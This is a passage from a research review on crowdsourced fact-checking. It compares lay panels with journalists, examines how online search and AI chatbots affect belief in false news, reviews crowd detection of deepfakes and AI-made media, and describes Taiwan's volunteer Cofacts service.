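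Godel and colleagues' result is also less certain than it looks. Resnick and colleagues compare 62% accuracy for the crowd with 69% for a single professional, and point out that with 135 articles, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points. The 7-point gap could be due to chance. Sanderson and Tucker gave figures for simple voting rules in which the gap was nearer 10 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

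The choice of fact-checkers could also matter, since each of the three studies employed between three and six, so one unusual fact-checker could shift the benchmark. Resnick and colleagues repeated their analysis of the Facebook articles with Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers in place of their own journalists and got similar results. They did not have the ratings to do the same for the other collection.

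When nobody searched, matching one journalist took 16.5 raters on the 98 stories from low-quality sites, compared with 7.7 on the full set. This supports Sanderson and Tucker's suspicion that crowds struggle when every story comes from a dubious source. With searching, the number for the low-quality stories fell to 3.9. However, the journalists agreed with one another much less on these stories, with a correlation of 0.47, so the benchmark was lower.

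Resnick and colleagues also emphasise how much the raters knew. They interpret the combined evidence to mean that a crowd that sees only headlines comes close to matching one journalist, a crowd that reads the article can beat one, a crowd that reads other people's evidence can beat two, and a crowd that searches for its own evidence can beat three. Godel and colleagues' raters read the full articles and still fell short, so how much raters know cannot be the whole explanation. Resnick and colleagues could not test whether the articles' freshness mattered, because their raters saw them weeks or months after publication.

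### When searching makes people believe false news

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in five experiments that searching online made people more likely to believe false stories (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). The team shared members with Godel and colleagues' team and chose articles in the same way, with professional fact-checkers deciding which ones were false. In the first experiment, participants judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and the team encouraged half of the participants to search. Searching raised the chance of rating a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to about 36%.

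In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched for evidence, and judged it again. Of those who first judged a false article to be false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who first judged it to be true changed their answer to false.

The timing of the searches alone can't reconcile the two teams' findings. Fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear, so a search for a false story in its first two days may find mostly copies of it, a situation that researchers call a data void. Resnick and colleagues' raters searched later, when more corrections should have been available. But when Aslett and colleagues repeated their second experiment with the same articles three to six months after publication, searching still raised belief in the false ones by 6.6 points.

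The quality of the search results explains more. In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Searching raised belief in false stories among people who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. When people searched for the article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a false article claiming that the United States faced an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" alone did.

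*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these searches and found that people who rejected a false story had made more queries, used fewer words from the headline and seen better sources. The team then tested four short search tips, such as using one's own words, on 200 people, and none significantly improved the results people saw. Good searching may be hard to teach with one on-screen sentence. Resnick and colleagues screened their raters, asked for evidence on both sides and required a link, so their raters probably searched more carefully than Aslett and colleagues' participants.

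Reliable search results do not explain why searching helped, because in Aslett and colleagues' data even people who saw only reliable sources were no better at rejecting false stories than people who had not searched. A likelier explanation is that searching also increased belief in true stories. In the last experiment, searching raised the chance of believing a false story by about 11 percentage points, a true story by 15, and a true story from a low-quality site by 23. People who distrust everything on a dubious site can learn from a search that some of its stories are true, which would bring their judgments closer to the journalists' on the kind of article where Resnick and colleagues saw a large gain.

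The two teams also measured different things. Correlation depends on how a panel orders the articles, so it would not change if the panel's trust in every article rose by the same amount. Aslett and colleagues counted how often individuals believed false stories, and that number would rise. Both findings can therefore be true. A platform that asked its raters to search would need to set its threshold for "misleading" using ratings from people who had also searched.

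The evidence of harm has weaknesses too. The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. They also studied individuals rather than panels. A panel can still reach the right verdict when the share of raters who are fooled rises from 30% to 36%, unless the rise is concentrated on a few articles that most people then get wrong.

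### Searching with an AI assistant

Resnick and colleagues' raters and Aslett and colleagues' participants searched for evidence between 2019 and 2021. People now often ask a chatbot instead. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (*@Grok Is This True?*, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

AI assistants may be better than a page of search results at handling false stories. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of results from traditional search engines. The AI summaries that now appear above search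 results failed more often than those pages.

Chatbots also answer questions about fresh news fairly well. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports, and the best answered over 90% correctly in multiple-choice form. However, a reliable outlet had already covered every one of these stories. A newly invented story is harder to check, because the chatbot may find nothing reliable about it.

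How an AI assistant affects people's judgement depends on whether it is right. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discuss each headline with a chatbot that searched the web, and rate it again. The team built left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots, whose verdicts were right 80% to 91% of the time. In the first of two experiments, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points when the chatbot correctly called them true, and fell by 0.96 when it wrongly called them false. The chatbot's political slant made little difference.

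The chatbots were highly consistent, giving nearly the same verdict to everyone who asked about a headline. If every member of a panel consults the same assistant and believes it, the whole panel will share its mistakes. An assistant that is wrong about one headline in ten will make the panel wrong about roughly one in ten, whatever its size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI assistance as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately consult a single authoritative source. These people may look independent to a platform because they never speak to each other.

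AI help may also leave raters less able to work alone. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI fact-checking system, had others search for themselves, and showed a control group unrelated news. The AI groups improved most in accuracy at first. Ten days later, without the system, they did no better than the control group on new claims, while the people who had searched for themselves kept a large advantage. The team recruited the self-search group later, so that comparison is weaker than the others.

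These experiments tested individuals, and none repeated Resnick and colleagues' comparison with panels that used AI. Berger and colleagues' results support collecting AI and human verdicts separately, but a platform would struggle to enforce this among raters working at home. Even raters told to use an ordinary search engine would often see the same AI summary first. In NPR's test, Google showed an AI summary for 27 of the 30 questions, so separate searches today may be much closer to the shared links of 2020.

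## Crowds judging whether media was made by AI

In the experiments described so far, lay panels judged whether news stories were accurate, and researchers scored them against fact-checkers' opinions. In experiments on synthetic media, panels judge whether AI produced a picture, voice, text or video, so researchers can score them against a known answer.

People judging alone mostly do badly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people could do better than guessing. Six concluded that they could, and seven drew no clear conclusion. Voices were the easiest to judge, with all three estimates clearly above chance, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

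The review probably somewhat understates how well people recognise AI-made media. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of raters rather than the number of judgements, so a study with very few raters could hardly ever count as better than chance. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course recognised AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time, but their result did not count as better than chance.

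In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) found much higher accuracy. Their 1,664 participants each judged 20 portraits and were right 85% of the time. The portraits came from a pool of 70 real photographs and 140 images generated by OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, so a person who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67% if every image was equally likely to be shown. Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points a year among people using phones.

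How well people spot AI-made media depends heavily on which program made it. In a test by Högemann and colleagues, one of the 30 that Ramos reviewed, people recognised 64% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev. An overall accuracy figure therefore partly reflects the researchers' choice of generators, and it goes out of date as new ones appear.

Most of these experiments also warn people that some items are fake, which social media doesn't do. In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) told 2,016 Americans that they would be rating how people in short videos communicate. The team explained deepfakes and asked whether the clips were real only after participants had watched two of them. Participants were right 51% of the time. In an earlier experiment with a warning, people judging clips from the same collection were right 66%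 of the time. The warning may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups differed in other ways and Lovato and colleagues' participants had to answer from memory. In a much smaller study in Ramos's review, 21 participants could tell a chatbot from a person in conversation 85% of the time when they knew that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time when they didn't.

### Averaging separate judgements

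*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the earlier of two experiments, both now several years old, that made the case for crowds as deepfake detectors.

Groh and colleagues showed people ten-second videos of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes, and asked how confident they were that each was fake. The 304 paid participants were right 66% of the time. Averaging their answers for each video raised accuracy to 76%. The best of 2,116 programs entered in a deepfake-detection competition correctly classified 80% of the same videos. The team considered the crowd and the software about equal, but the sample happened to be easier for the software, which had scored only 65% on the competition's full set of 4,000 videos.

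The recruits were better at recognising real videos (75%) than deepfakes (57%). They tended to assume that a video was real, and averaging their judgments does not remove this shared error.

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on speech, with 529 people listening to English or Mandarin clips. Those who heard one clip at a time caught 73% of the fakes but also called 32% of the genuine recordings fake. Averaging everyone's answers for each clip raised the area under the curve from about 0.75 for single listeners to about 0.95. Playing people five sample fakes beforehand improved individual accuracy by just under four percentage points, but the benefit disappeared after averaging.

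Software did better than the crowd on material like its training data and far worse on other material. Detectors that Mai and colleagues trained on the two voices used in the test separated real from fake speech perfectly. Detectors trained on other recordings scored 0.25, which is worse than guessing, because they often misclassified genuine speech as fake. The crowd needed no training on either voice. The experiment used only one speaker per language and a speech generator that was already old, so it provides little evidence about current voice clones.

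In *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, Kramer and Cartledge (2024) had each participant rate a set of real and synthetic faces twice. Averaging ratings from different people improved detection, but averaging one person's two ratings brought little benefit. A person who misjudges a face once will probably misjudge it again, whereas someone else may notice a different clue.

The best recent result for crowds comes from *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026). The work began when an American judge sent the team a video of himself chopping wood and asked for a deepfake of it. Detection software failed to recognise the fakes. The team suspected that the moving camera and the partly hidden face were to blame, since researchers usually test detectors on videos of well-lit people facing forward.

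The team built two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. One set came from YouTube footage in an existing collection. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing ordinary things such as drinking coffee, and the team swapped their faces using publicly available tools. A hundred people rated 60 videos from each set, so each video received about six ratings. Individuals were right 74% of the time on the YouTube videos and 78% on the home videos. Combining each video's ratings raised accuracy to 89% and 93%. The 95 detectors averaged 61% and 54%.

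These combined scores gave more weight to raters who had done well on their other videos. To calculate those weights, a platform would have to mix test items with known answers into its raters' work.

### When most people miss the same fakes

Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, got a very different result with ten judgements per video. They took 48 videos from each of two collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge. A quarter of the videos were authentic, and the rest had altered sound, pictures or both. In October 2025, 240 paid workers, nearly all living in the United States, judged four videos each. The team took a majority vote on each video and counted ties as authentic.

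The majority vote missed 72% of the manipulated videos from AV-Deepfake1M and 44% of those from the Trusted Media Challenge. It wrongly flagged one of the 12 authentic videos (8%) in each set.

Single judgements missed fewer fakes than panel votes did, at 55% and 37%, but raised more false alarms, at 22.5%. Voting removed most of the false alarms because most people recognised the authentic videos, but the panel missed every fake that most people took for authentic. On AV-Deepfake1M the panel was less accurate than its average member.

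| Study and material | Judgements per video | One person | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, videos of actors | Over 100 | 66% | 76% |
| Postiglione and colleagues, YouTube videos | About 6 | 74% | 89% |
| Postiglione and colleagues, home videos | About 6 | 78% | 93% |
| Soprano and colleagues, Trusted Media Challenge | 10 | 67% | 65% |
| Soprano and colleagues, AV-Deepfake1M | 10 | 53% | 44% |

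The table gives the share of all videos, real and fake, that people judged correctly. Three-quarters of Soprano and colleagues' videos were fakes, compared with half in the other studies, so a tendency to miss fakes lowers their figures more. A worker who called every one of their videos manipulated would have scored 75%.

Panel size explains little here. Six raters did better on the home videos than over a hundred did on the videos of actors, because the home videos were easier to judge. A panel's success depends on how many people recognise each fake. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants detected 71% of "easy" deepfake videos and 25% of "very difficult" ones. A large panel will recognise almost every easy fake but almost none of the very difficult ones.

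The same problem is less obvious in the Trusted Media Challenge videos. The average worker caught 63% of the fakes. If every fake had been equally hard to spot, a panel of ten would have missed about 29% of them, but it missed 44%, so the mistakes must have been concentrated on particular videos. Many of these had both altered sound and altered pictures, and workers judged such videos authentic 58% of the time. If 58% of people miss a fake, a panel of 101 misses it about 95% of the time.

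Soprano and colleagues also tried giving more weight to workers who were right about their other videos. This caught 36% of the AV-Deepfake1M fakes, compared with 28% under majority voting, and 67% of the other fakes, compared with 56%. False alarms rose to three of the 12 authentic videos in one collection and two in the other, and the overall improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Each worker had judged only four videos, so the weights depended on three other answers, compared with 59 in Postiglione and colleagues' study.

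Lowering the threshold might work better than adding weights. People judged the AV-Deepfake1M fakes to be manipulated about 45% of the time, compared with 22.5% for authentic videos, so a large panel could flag any video that at least a third of its members judged manipulated. Soprano and colleagues didn't test this rule. No way of counting votes can catch a fake that looks no more suspicious than a real video.

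Some of the errors may come from the task itself. The instructions did not remind workers to turn their sound on, and anyone watching on mute would have missed altered speech. Muted sound can't explain all the errors, because workers also judged 58% of the AV-Deepfake1M videos with only the pictures altered to be genuine. Workers who noticed a problem often misidentified it. When they flagged a Trusted Media Challenge video with false sound and genuine pictures, they blamed the pictures alone 72% of the time.

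### Adding a detector to the crowd

People and detection software often fail on different items, so combining them is attractive. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, found that algorithms struggled with deepfakes that people spotted very easily. In Postiglione and colleagues' study, people mostly erred by taking fake videos for real, while detectors mostly made the opposite error.

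Groh and colleagues tested what they called a machine-informed crowd. Each person gave an answer about a video, then saw the software's estimate of how likely it was to be fake and could revise their answer. According to Lovato and colleagues, this raised individual accuracy from 66% to 73%. Groh and colleagues report that people and software together were more accurate than either alone.

Bad estimates from the software often made people less accurate. A typical participant spent 22 seconds on a video before answering and 3 seconds deciding whether to change the answer after seeing the estimate. The software did not indicate when its estimates were unreliable. It estimated a 2% probability that a deepfake of North Korean leader Kim Jong-un was fake, and an 8% probability for one of Vladimir Putin. Most participants did better than the software on a small set of real and fake videos of the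 two leaders, perhaps because they knew something about the men and what they were likely to say.

On 10 datasets, including Groh and colleagues' deepfakes, Berger and colleagues found that having a person and an AI judge separately, with a second person settling disagreements, beat giving people AI advice. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while a second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people who received its advice did better, keeping their own correct answer 80% of the time. People stick to their first judgement whether or not it is right, because they cannot tell good advice from bad.

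Across the 10 datasets, separate judgement was about 10 percentage points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. By those averages, separate judgement is more accurate overall whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and the AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time.

That threshold matters for deepfakes because detectors can fall close to it on unfamiliar material. Postiglione and colleagues also combined separate judgements from people and detectors, giving the two groups equal weight. On the YouTube videos, the detectors together were right 87% of the time, people alone 89%, and the combination 94%. On the home videos, the detectors together were right only 61% of the time, people alone 93%, and the combination 92%. Adding the detectors did remove the confident errors in people's combined ratings, which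 had occurred on 1% of the home videos.

Berger and colleagues' method also requires the second person to judge better than chance, and in one dataset, on deceptive hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time. In three comparisons on those reviews, giving people the AI's answer with an explanation worked better than keeping the human and AI judgements separate. People judged AI-written text at close to chance in most of the studies Ramos reviewed, so a second human opinion may add least when the media is text.

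### Suspicion on r/RealOrAI

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the material and the participants. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, instead studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum that people join for fun. Members post pictures, videos and sound clips and argue about whether AI made them. Anyone who says an item is AI-generated must give a reason.

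Some members post items whose origin they already know, to test the others. After 12 hours a bot turns the comments into a score between 0 (everybody thinks it is real) and 1 (everybody thinks it is AI), and publishes the correct answer if the poster has supplied it. Elmas found 285 posts with both a score and an answer. The group was right on 72.3% of them, counting any score above 0.5 as a verdict of AI, compared with 58% for calling every item real.

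The group called 55 of the 166 real items AI (a third) and missed 24 of the 119 AI items (a fifth). This is the opposite of the pattern in Soprano and colleagues' experiment. People who have joined a forum to hunt for AI are presumably quicker to suspect it than paid workers with no particular interest.

Over the year that Elmas studied, the odds that the group would label a real item as AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. The group also seemed to get better at catching AI items at roughly the same rate, though that trend fell just short of statistical significance. The two changes nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not fall significantly, although the paper's introduction describes a decline. Members seem to have become more likely to suspect AI but no better at telling AI items from real ones. Elmas could not rule out other causes, such as better image generators or a change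 in what people posted.

In Groh and colleagues' experiment, recruits became slightly more likely to call a video a deepfake with each one they watched. By the twentieth, they were about 18% better at detecting deepfakes and 18% worse at recognising real videos, with no change in overall accuracy. Mai and colleagues describe an image-detection experiment in which showing people sample fakes and pointing out their flaws helped them catch more fakes but also led them to reject more genuine pictures. Campaigns that teach the public to watch for AI may therefore increase false accusations unless people also learn how to recognise authentic material.

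Forum members can read each other's comments before replying, so they aren't strictly a lay panel. Elmas notes that this may create herding, but did not measure how much. Seeing others' comments also lets one person's discovery settle the matter for everyone. About 70% of the comments that gave reasons relied on how an item looked or sounded, such as odd hands or blurred edges. Only 3.9% cited provenance, meaning the commenter had traced the item's origin, for example with a reverse image search. In the bot's short summaries of discussions, the share citing provenance was 20.6%. Elmas describes this as an amplification of 4.3 times (the increase divided by the starting rate) and interprets it as a sign that group discussion surfaces reliable evidence.

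Part of that increase probably occurs because a summary covers many comments. If 3.9% of comments mention a source, about 21% of discussions with six comments will contain at least one mention by chance. Also, most of the summaries came from posts in which the poster didn't know the answer and wanted help. In posts that test the group, the rules forbid giving the answer away, which discourages people from sharing a source.

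Still, a vote cannot supply evidence of provenance. If one member in twenty finds the original photograph, the others can outvote that member, but in a discussion they can adopt the finding. Elmas points out that they can just as easily adopt a false claim to have found the original. Resnick and colleagues' raters faced the same trade-off, and did better when they searched separately than when they read shared links.

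For comparison, Elmas cites a 2025 online game in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 separate judgements of images and were right 62% of the time. The forum's 72% is higher, but its members judged different items and had chosen to spend their time on the subject, so the gap doesn't show that discussion works better than separate voting.

### Professionals and experienced users

None of the panels in the table above was compared with trained people. Groh and colleagues and Postiglione and colleagues compared people with software instead. The evidence on professionals comes mainly from separate experiments, most of which tested subject-matter experts rather than experts in detecting fakes.

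In the studies Ramos reviewed, 20 experienced oral and facial surgeons correctly judged whether AI or a person wrote research manuscripts 54% of the time. Readers on a medical school's admissions committee scored 56% on personal statements, and security professionals scored 57% on phishing material. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. Twenty language instructors scored 28% on translations, much worse than guessing. These scores are about what untrained people achieve on text, so subject expertise doesn't seem to help much in telling AI writing from human writing.

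The two physical therapy raters, who scored 97% and 99%, are an exception. Two poetry critics also recognised an AI-written poem, but they could easily have been right by luck.

Experience with AI writing may matter more than professional status. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, hired people to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. Those who often used chatbots for their own writing did this very well without special training. A majority vote of five of them was wrong on only one article and did better than most of the detection software the team tried, even though the team had paraphrased or otherwise altered some of the AI-written articles to escape detection.

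That result is the strongest case for crowds in this research, but it doesn't support using an ordinary crowd. Although the five were lay people with no training in fact-checking, their habits set them apart from the general population, as political knowledge did for the best raters in Godel and colleagues' study. A platform would have to find such people, and the signs they look for may change when new models write differently.

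Kim and Kim's participants also judged portraits somewhat better if they reported seeing more AI content or felt more confident in their ability. In r/RealOrAI, commenters who mentioned specific knowledge of AI tools or first-hand experience of what a picture showed argued more often that the item was real than that it was AI. For example, a member who owns horses can say whether a horse moves that way. Such people may be particularly useful for countering false accusations that real media is AI, but Elmas did not measure whether they were right more often.

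Evidence is mixed on whether professionals are better at spotting AI-generated pictures. Högemann and colleagues found no significant advantage for people who worked in the media or had experience of editing images. Elmas describes a 2024 experiment by Ha and colleagues in which paid online workers, professional artists, experts and detection software judged the same works of art, and each group failed in different ways. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite a study in which people who had worked with microscope images of tissue were better than others at recognising artificial ones. Groh and colleagues note that forensic examiners are significantly better than ordinary people at deciding whether two photographs show the same face, though face-recognition software often beats them. That advantage may not carry over to spotting synthetic faces, which is a different skill.

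### Why "made by AI" doesn't mean "misleading"

Even a panel that recognised AI-made posts perfectly would be a poor fact-checker. Suppose that AI made 200 of 1,000 posts, and that 40 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800 are misleading. Flagging every AI-made post would wrongly flag 160 posts that aren't misleading and miss 80 of the 120 that are. These numbers are invented, but most of the fact-checking articles that EDMO counts are also about something other than AI.

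Soprano and colleagues point out that ordinary editing can mislead as well as any deepfake, for example when somebody joins fragments of a speech so that they sound like a continuous quotation. In November 2025, the BBC's director-general and the head of its news division resigned over such an edit in a documentary about Donald Trump. The fragments in such a clip are authentic, but together they give a false impression. A panel might catch the edit by searching for the full speech, but not by looking for strange hands or an unnatural voice.

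The boundary between real and synthetic media is also becoming harder to draw. About 4% of the reasoned comments on r/RealOrAI argued that an item was neither real nor AI-generated, but made by a person using Photoshop or computer graphics. Photographs altered with an AI tool don't fit either answer well. Whether such a photograph misleads depends on what was changed and what the caption claims.

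Wrongly calling real content AI is also harmful. Postiglione and colleagues point out that people who want to escape responsibility can dismiss genuine footage as synthetic, and a suspicious crowd would help them. On r/RealOrAI, a third of authentic items receive a verdict of AI. At that rate, a politician caught on video would have a fair chance of a crowd agreeing that the video is fake, and a fact-checking system that published such verdicts would itself spread misinformation.

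None of the experiments described here tested a lay panel on AI-written false news, which raises questions of both accuracy and authorship. Russell and colleagues asked their readers who had written an article, not whether it was true. The news-rating studies of 2021 asked whether articles were true, but used material from before AI-written news was common. A direct test would need true and false articles by both people and AI, with separate panels judging accuracy and authorship. It could show whether fluent AI writing makes a false story harder for a crowd to reject, and whether readers who recognise AI writing unfairly mark down true stories.

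## Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking service in Taiwan

In most experiments described so far, researchers recruited the raters and decided what they would judge. On Cofacts, a volunteer service in Taiwan, members of the public send in messages they doubt, and anyone can write an answer. Volunteers from g0v, a Taiwanese community that builds public-interest software, started Cofacts in 2016.

Cofacts deals mainly with LINE, a messaging app that about 17 million people in Taiwan were using in 2018. Rumours in private chats are hard for journalists to find because only the chat's members can see them. The same rumours also keep coming back. As Ballısoy (2026) recounts in *Kalabalık doğrularsa*, founder Johnson Liang had the idea for Cofacts after seeing the inbox of MyGoPen, another Taiwanese fact-checking project, fill up with hundreds of messages asking the same question.

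### From a forwarded message to an answer

A user who receives a doubtful message forwards it to the Cofacts chatbot on LINE, which searches a public database for the same message. If volunteers have already written replies to it, the chatbot sends the user all of them. If they haven't, the user can add the message to the database, where any registered volunteer can research it and write a reply.

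Volunteers give each reply one of four labels: the message contains misinformation, contains correct information, contains personal opinion, or can't be fact-checked. For opinions, they supply pieces written from other standpoints, an option that Taiwan Insight's *The Bot Fighting Disinformation* (2022) describes as unique to Cofacts. According to *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management* (Chen, 2026), Cofacts encourages volunteers to cite sources but doesn't require it. It also doesn't vet volunteers, and they can stay anonymous.

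Other users then vote the reply up or down, and anyone who disagrees can add a competing one. The chatbot sends the first reply to the person who asked and to anyone who later forwards the same message. Over three months in 2018, the chatbot received more than 46,000 messages and answered 35,180 of them, about three in four, with replies that volunteers had already written.

Many people read the replies without using the chatbot. When Code for All interviewed the founders for *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts* (2023), more than 500,000 people had found the website that month, compared with about 57,000 who had used the chatbot.

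### How the volunteers compared with professionals

Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, compared Cofacts with two professional services: MyGoPen, which had by then become a company, and the Taiwan FactCheck Center, a non-profit staffed by trained journalists. They used more than 55,000 replies by Cofacts volunteers and 2,631 articles the professionals had published by May 2021.

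To find rumours that both sides had checked, they scored how closely the characters in two texts matched. They paired a forwarded message with a professional article if the message and the article's title or summary scored at least 0.6 out of 1, and if the two fact-checks appeared within 45 days of each other. This matched 1,222 professional articles, nearly half of the total, but only 2.4% of the volunteers' fact-checks.

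Two native speakers checked a sample of pairs. Of the 100 pairs that scored above 0.7, 98 were about the same thing. Of the 100 that scored below 0.6, 37 were also about the same thing, so the method missed many matches. The study also accepted pairs that scored between 0.6 and 0.7, but the sample included none of these.

The volunteers and the professionals covered a similar mix of topics. Zhao and Naaman sorted the fact-checks in two automatic ways, and neither showed a statistically significant difference. Volunteers seemed to write more about scams and local politics, and professionals more about subjects that need expertise, but these are tendencies at most. The volunteers covered far more messages. They wrote about twenty times as many replies as the professionals wrote articles, although some replies only passed on what a professional had written.

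Volunteers did better on speed. In 897 of the matched pairs, a professional article already existed when the request reached Cofacts, and in 454 of these a volunteer answered with a link to one of the two professional sites. In the other 879, neither side had a ready answer at the start. Volunteers answered on an earlier day in 618 of them (70%), on the same day in 196 (22%) and on a later day in 65 (7%). Zhao and Naaman also report 754 wins for the volunteers, which presumably includes some of the same-day cases. The volunteers' lead was smaller on requests that neither side answered within 24 hours. Professionals were first on 22% of those, compared with 4% of the rest.

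The timing method favours Cofacts because it counts from when somebody forwarded the message there, and the professionals might not have heard of the rumour yet. The comparison also leaves out requests that the professionals never took up. Volunteers typically took about 12 hours to answer those, compared with 17 minutes when they could use an existing professional article.

**Accuracy.** The volunteers agreed with the professionals on 317 of 321 messages, or 98.8%. Zhao and Naaman treated the professionals' label as correct, used the majority of the volunteers' true or false labels as the crowd's verdict, and left out messages that professionals had checked first.

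That figure is less impressive than it looks. The professionals had called 309 of the 321 messages false, so a volunteer who called every message false would have agreed with them 96% of the time. The volunteers did better because they also recognised all 12 true messages, but 12 is too few to show how often Cofacts labels a true message false.

The four disagreements weren't clear mistakes. In one, a volunteer confirmed that a new medical technology was on the market, while a hospital told MyGoPen it didn't have the technology. In another, about a haze warning, both sides were right when they wrote. However, the study counted only plain verdicts of true or false. Volunteers had labelled about a third of all their replies as opinion or impossible to fact-check, so the study mostly left out the harder political arguments.

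Most requests also had few replies to combine. Among matched requests with clear verdicts, 61% had a single reply and 28% had two. One account wrote 222 of the 363 replies in the final comparison. The result is good evidence that some motivated volunteers can check everyday rumours about as well as professionals, but it doesn't show that combining many people's judgements produces that accuracy.

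Zhao and Naaman's fourth measure, "viability", is how useful readers are likely to find the fact-checks, not whether the service can sustain itself. They picked 40 false stories that both professionals and volunteers had checked and gave seven Taiwanese graduate students one fact-check of each, without saying who had written it. The students rated the professionals' articles as more objective and persuasive, and the volunteers' as clearer.

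| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Volunteers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | 3.79 | 4.16 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.83 | 4.14 |
| Clarity | 4.24 | 4.01 |

All three gaps were small but statistically significant, though the significance is probably overstated because the test treated 280 ratings from seven people as independent. The sample also left out replies that only linked to a professional article, so it contained the volunteers' more substantial work. The students judged how persuasive the articles were, which is different from whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

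### Answers on request, without a vote

Cofacts relies on a few people who are willing to research an answer, whereas the lay panels in the earlier experiments combined many quick judgements. Zhao and Naaman describe the Cofacts approach as motivating the best of the crowd rather than finding its average. Godel and colleagues also found that choosing knowledgeable raters helped.

Volunteers work on what people forward, so they deal with rumours that somebody doubts, including scams and food scares that might never spread on a public platform. But if everyone in a chat believes a false message, nobody may send it in. The answer goes to the person who asked. Others in the chat see it only if that person shares it or they look it up, whereas a note under a public post can reach every reader.

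Cofacts has no equivalent of the bridging rule in Community Notes, because it doesn't test whether people from different political camps agree with a reply. Each reply appears as soon as somebody writes it, which helps to explain the speed. Chen explains that the aim is to let several interpretations stand side by side, and Cofacts tells visitors to its website that "there is no omniscient judge".

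But a biased reply can go out just as quickly. Chen acknowledges the risk of bias and coordinated manipulation, and says that Cofacts relies on other users to challenge bad replies in public. That works only if someone challenges them, and most of the requests in Zhao and Naaman's accuracy sample had just one reply.

Volunteers may also share blind spots. Lee (2024), a co-founder of Cofacts, reports in *How Cofacts is Combating Disinformation through Civic Collaboration* that over 85% of the more than 2,000 people Cofacts surveyed through LINE believed that disinformation came from China. Lee was worried about the people who thought it came from within Taiwan. China does run influence campaigns against Taiwan, but volunteers who expect falsehoods to come from China might check local ones less closely. Zhao and Naaman did not test for such a shared error.

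### A dozen active editors

By mid-2021, 1,823 people had written at least one reply on Cofacts, but one account had written about 48% of all replies and eight others about a third. Contributions to Community Notes on X are also concentrated among a minority of users.

The core volunteers were also faster. About 40% of their replies came more than a day after the request, compared with 61% of everyone else's. Even excluding the nine busiest accounts, volunteers answered before the professionals in more than 80% of the cases where no professional article already existed.

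Cofacts says on its home page that it receives about 250 new messages a week from about 210 people, and that fewer than 12 active editors help answer them. That is at least 20 messages a week per editor if they answer everything. In *CoFacts*, Wu (2018) reported about 150 new messages a week and 400 volunteer editors, although the 400 probably included many who seldom wrote anything. If so, weekly messages have grown by about two-thirds without an obvious increase in active editors.

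Elections put the most strain on volunteers. Before and after Taiwan's 2024 elections, according to Lee, rumours circulated about egg prices, a candidate's supposed illegitimate child, and the danger of war if the governing party won. In its MIT Solve funding proposal, *Accelerating crowd-sourced fact-checking chatbot system*, Cofacts said that volunteers could hardly keep up with the false messages that went viral during elections. It proposed paying for each new report that met a set standard and forming a small official team to write fact-checks to international professional norms.

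Chen considers sustainability the most persistent problem. Cofacts carries no advertising and relies on small donations, occasional grants and unpaid work. It set up a legal association in 2023 to make fundraising easier, and sometimes gives its best contributors small rewards. This independence protects it from commercial and government pressure but makes long-term planning difficult.

### AI help before a person replies

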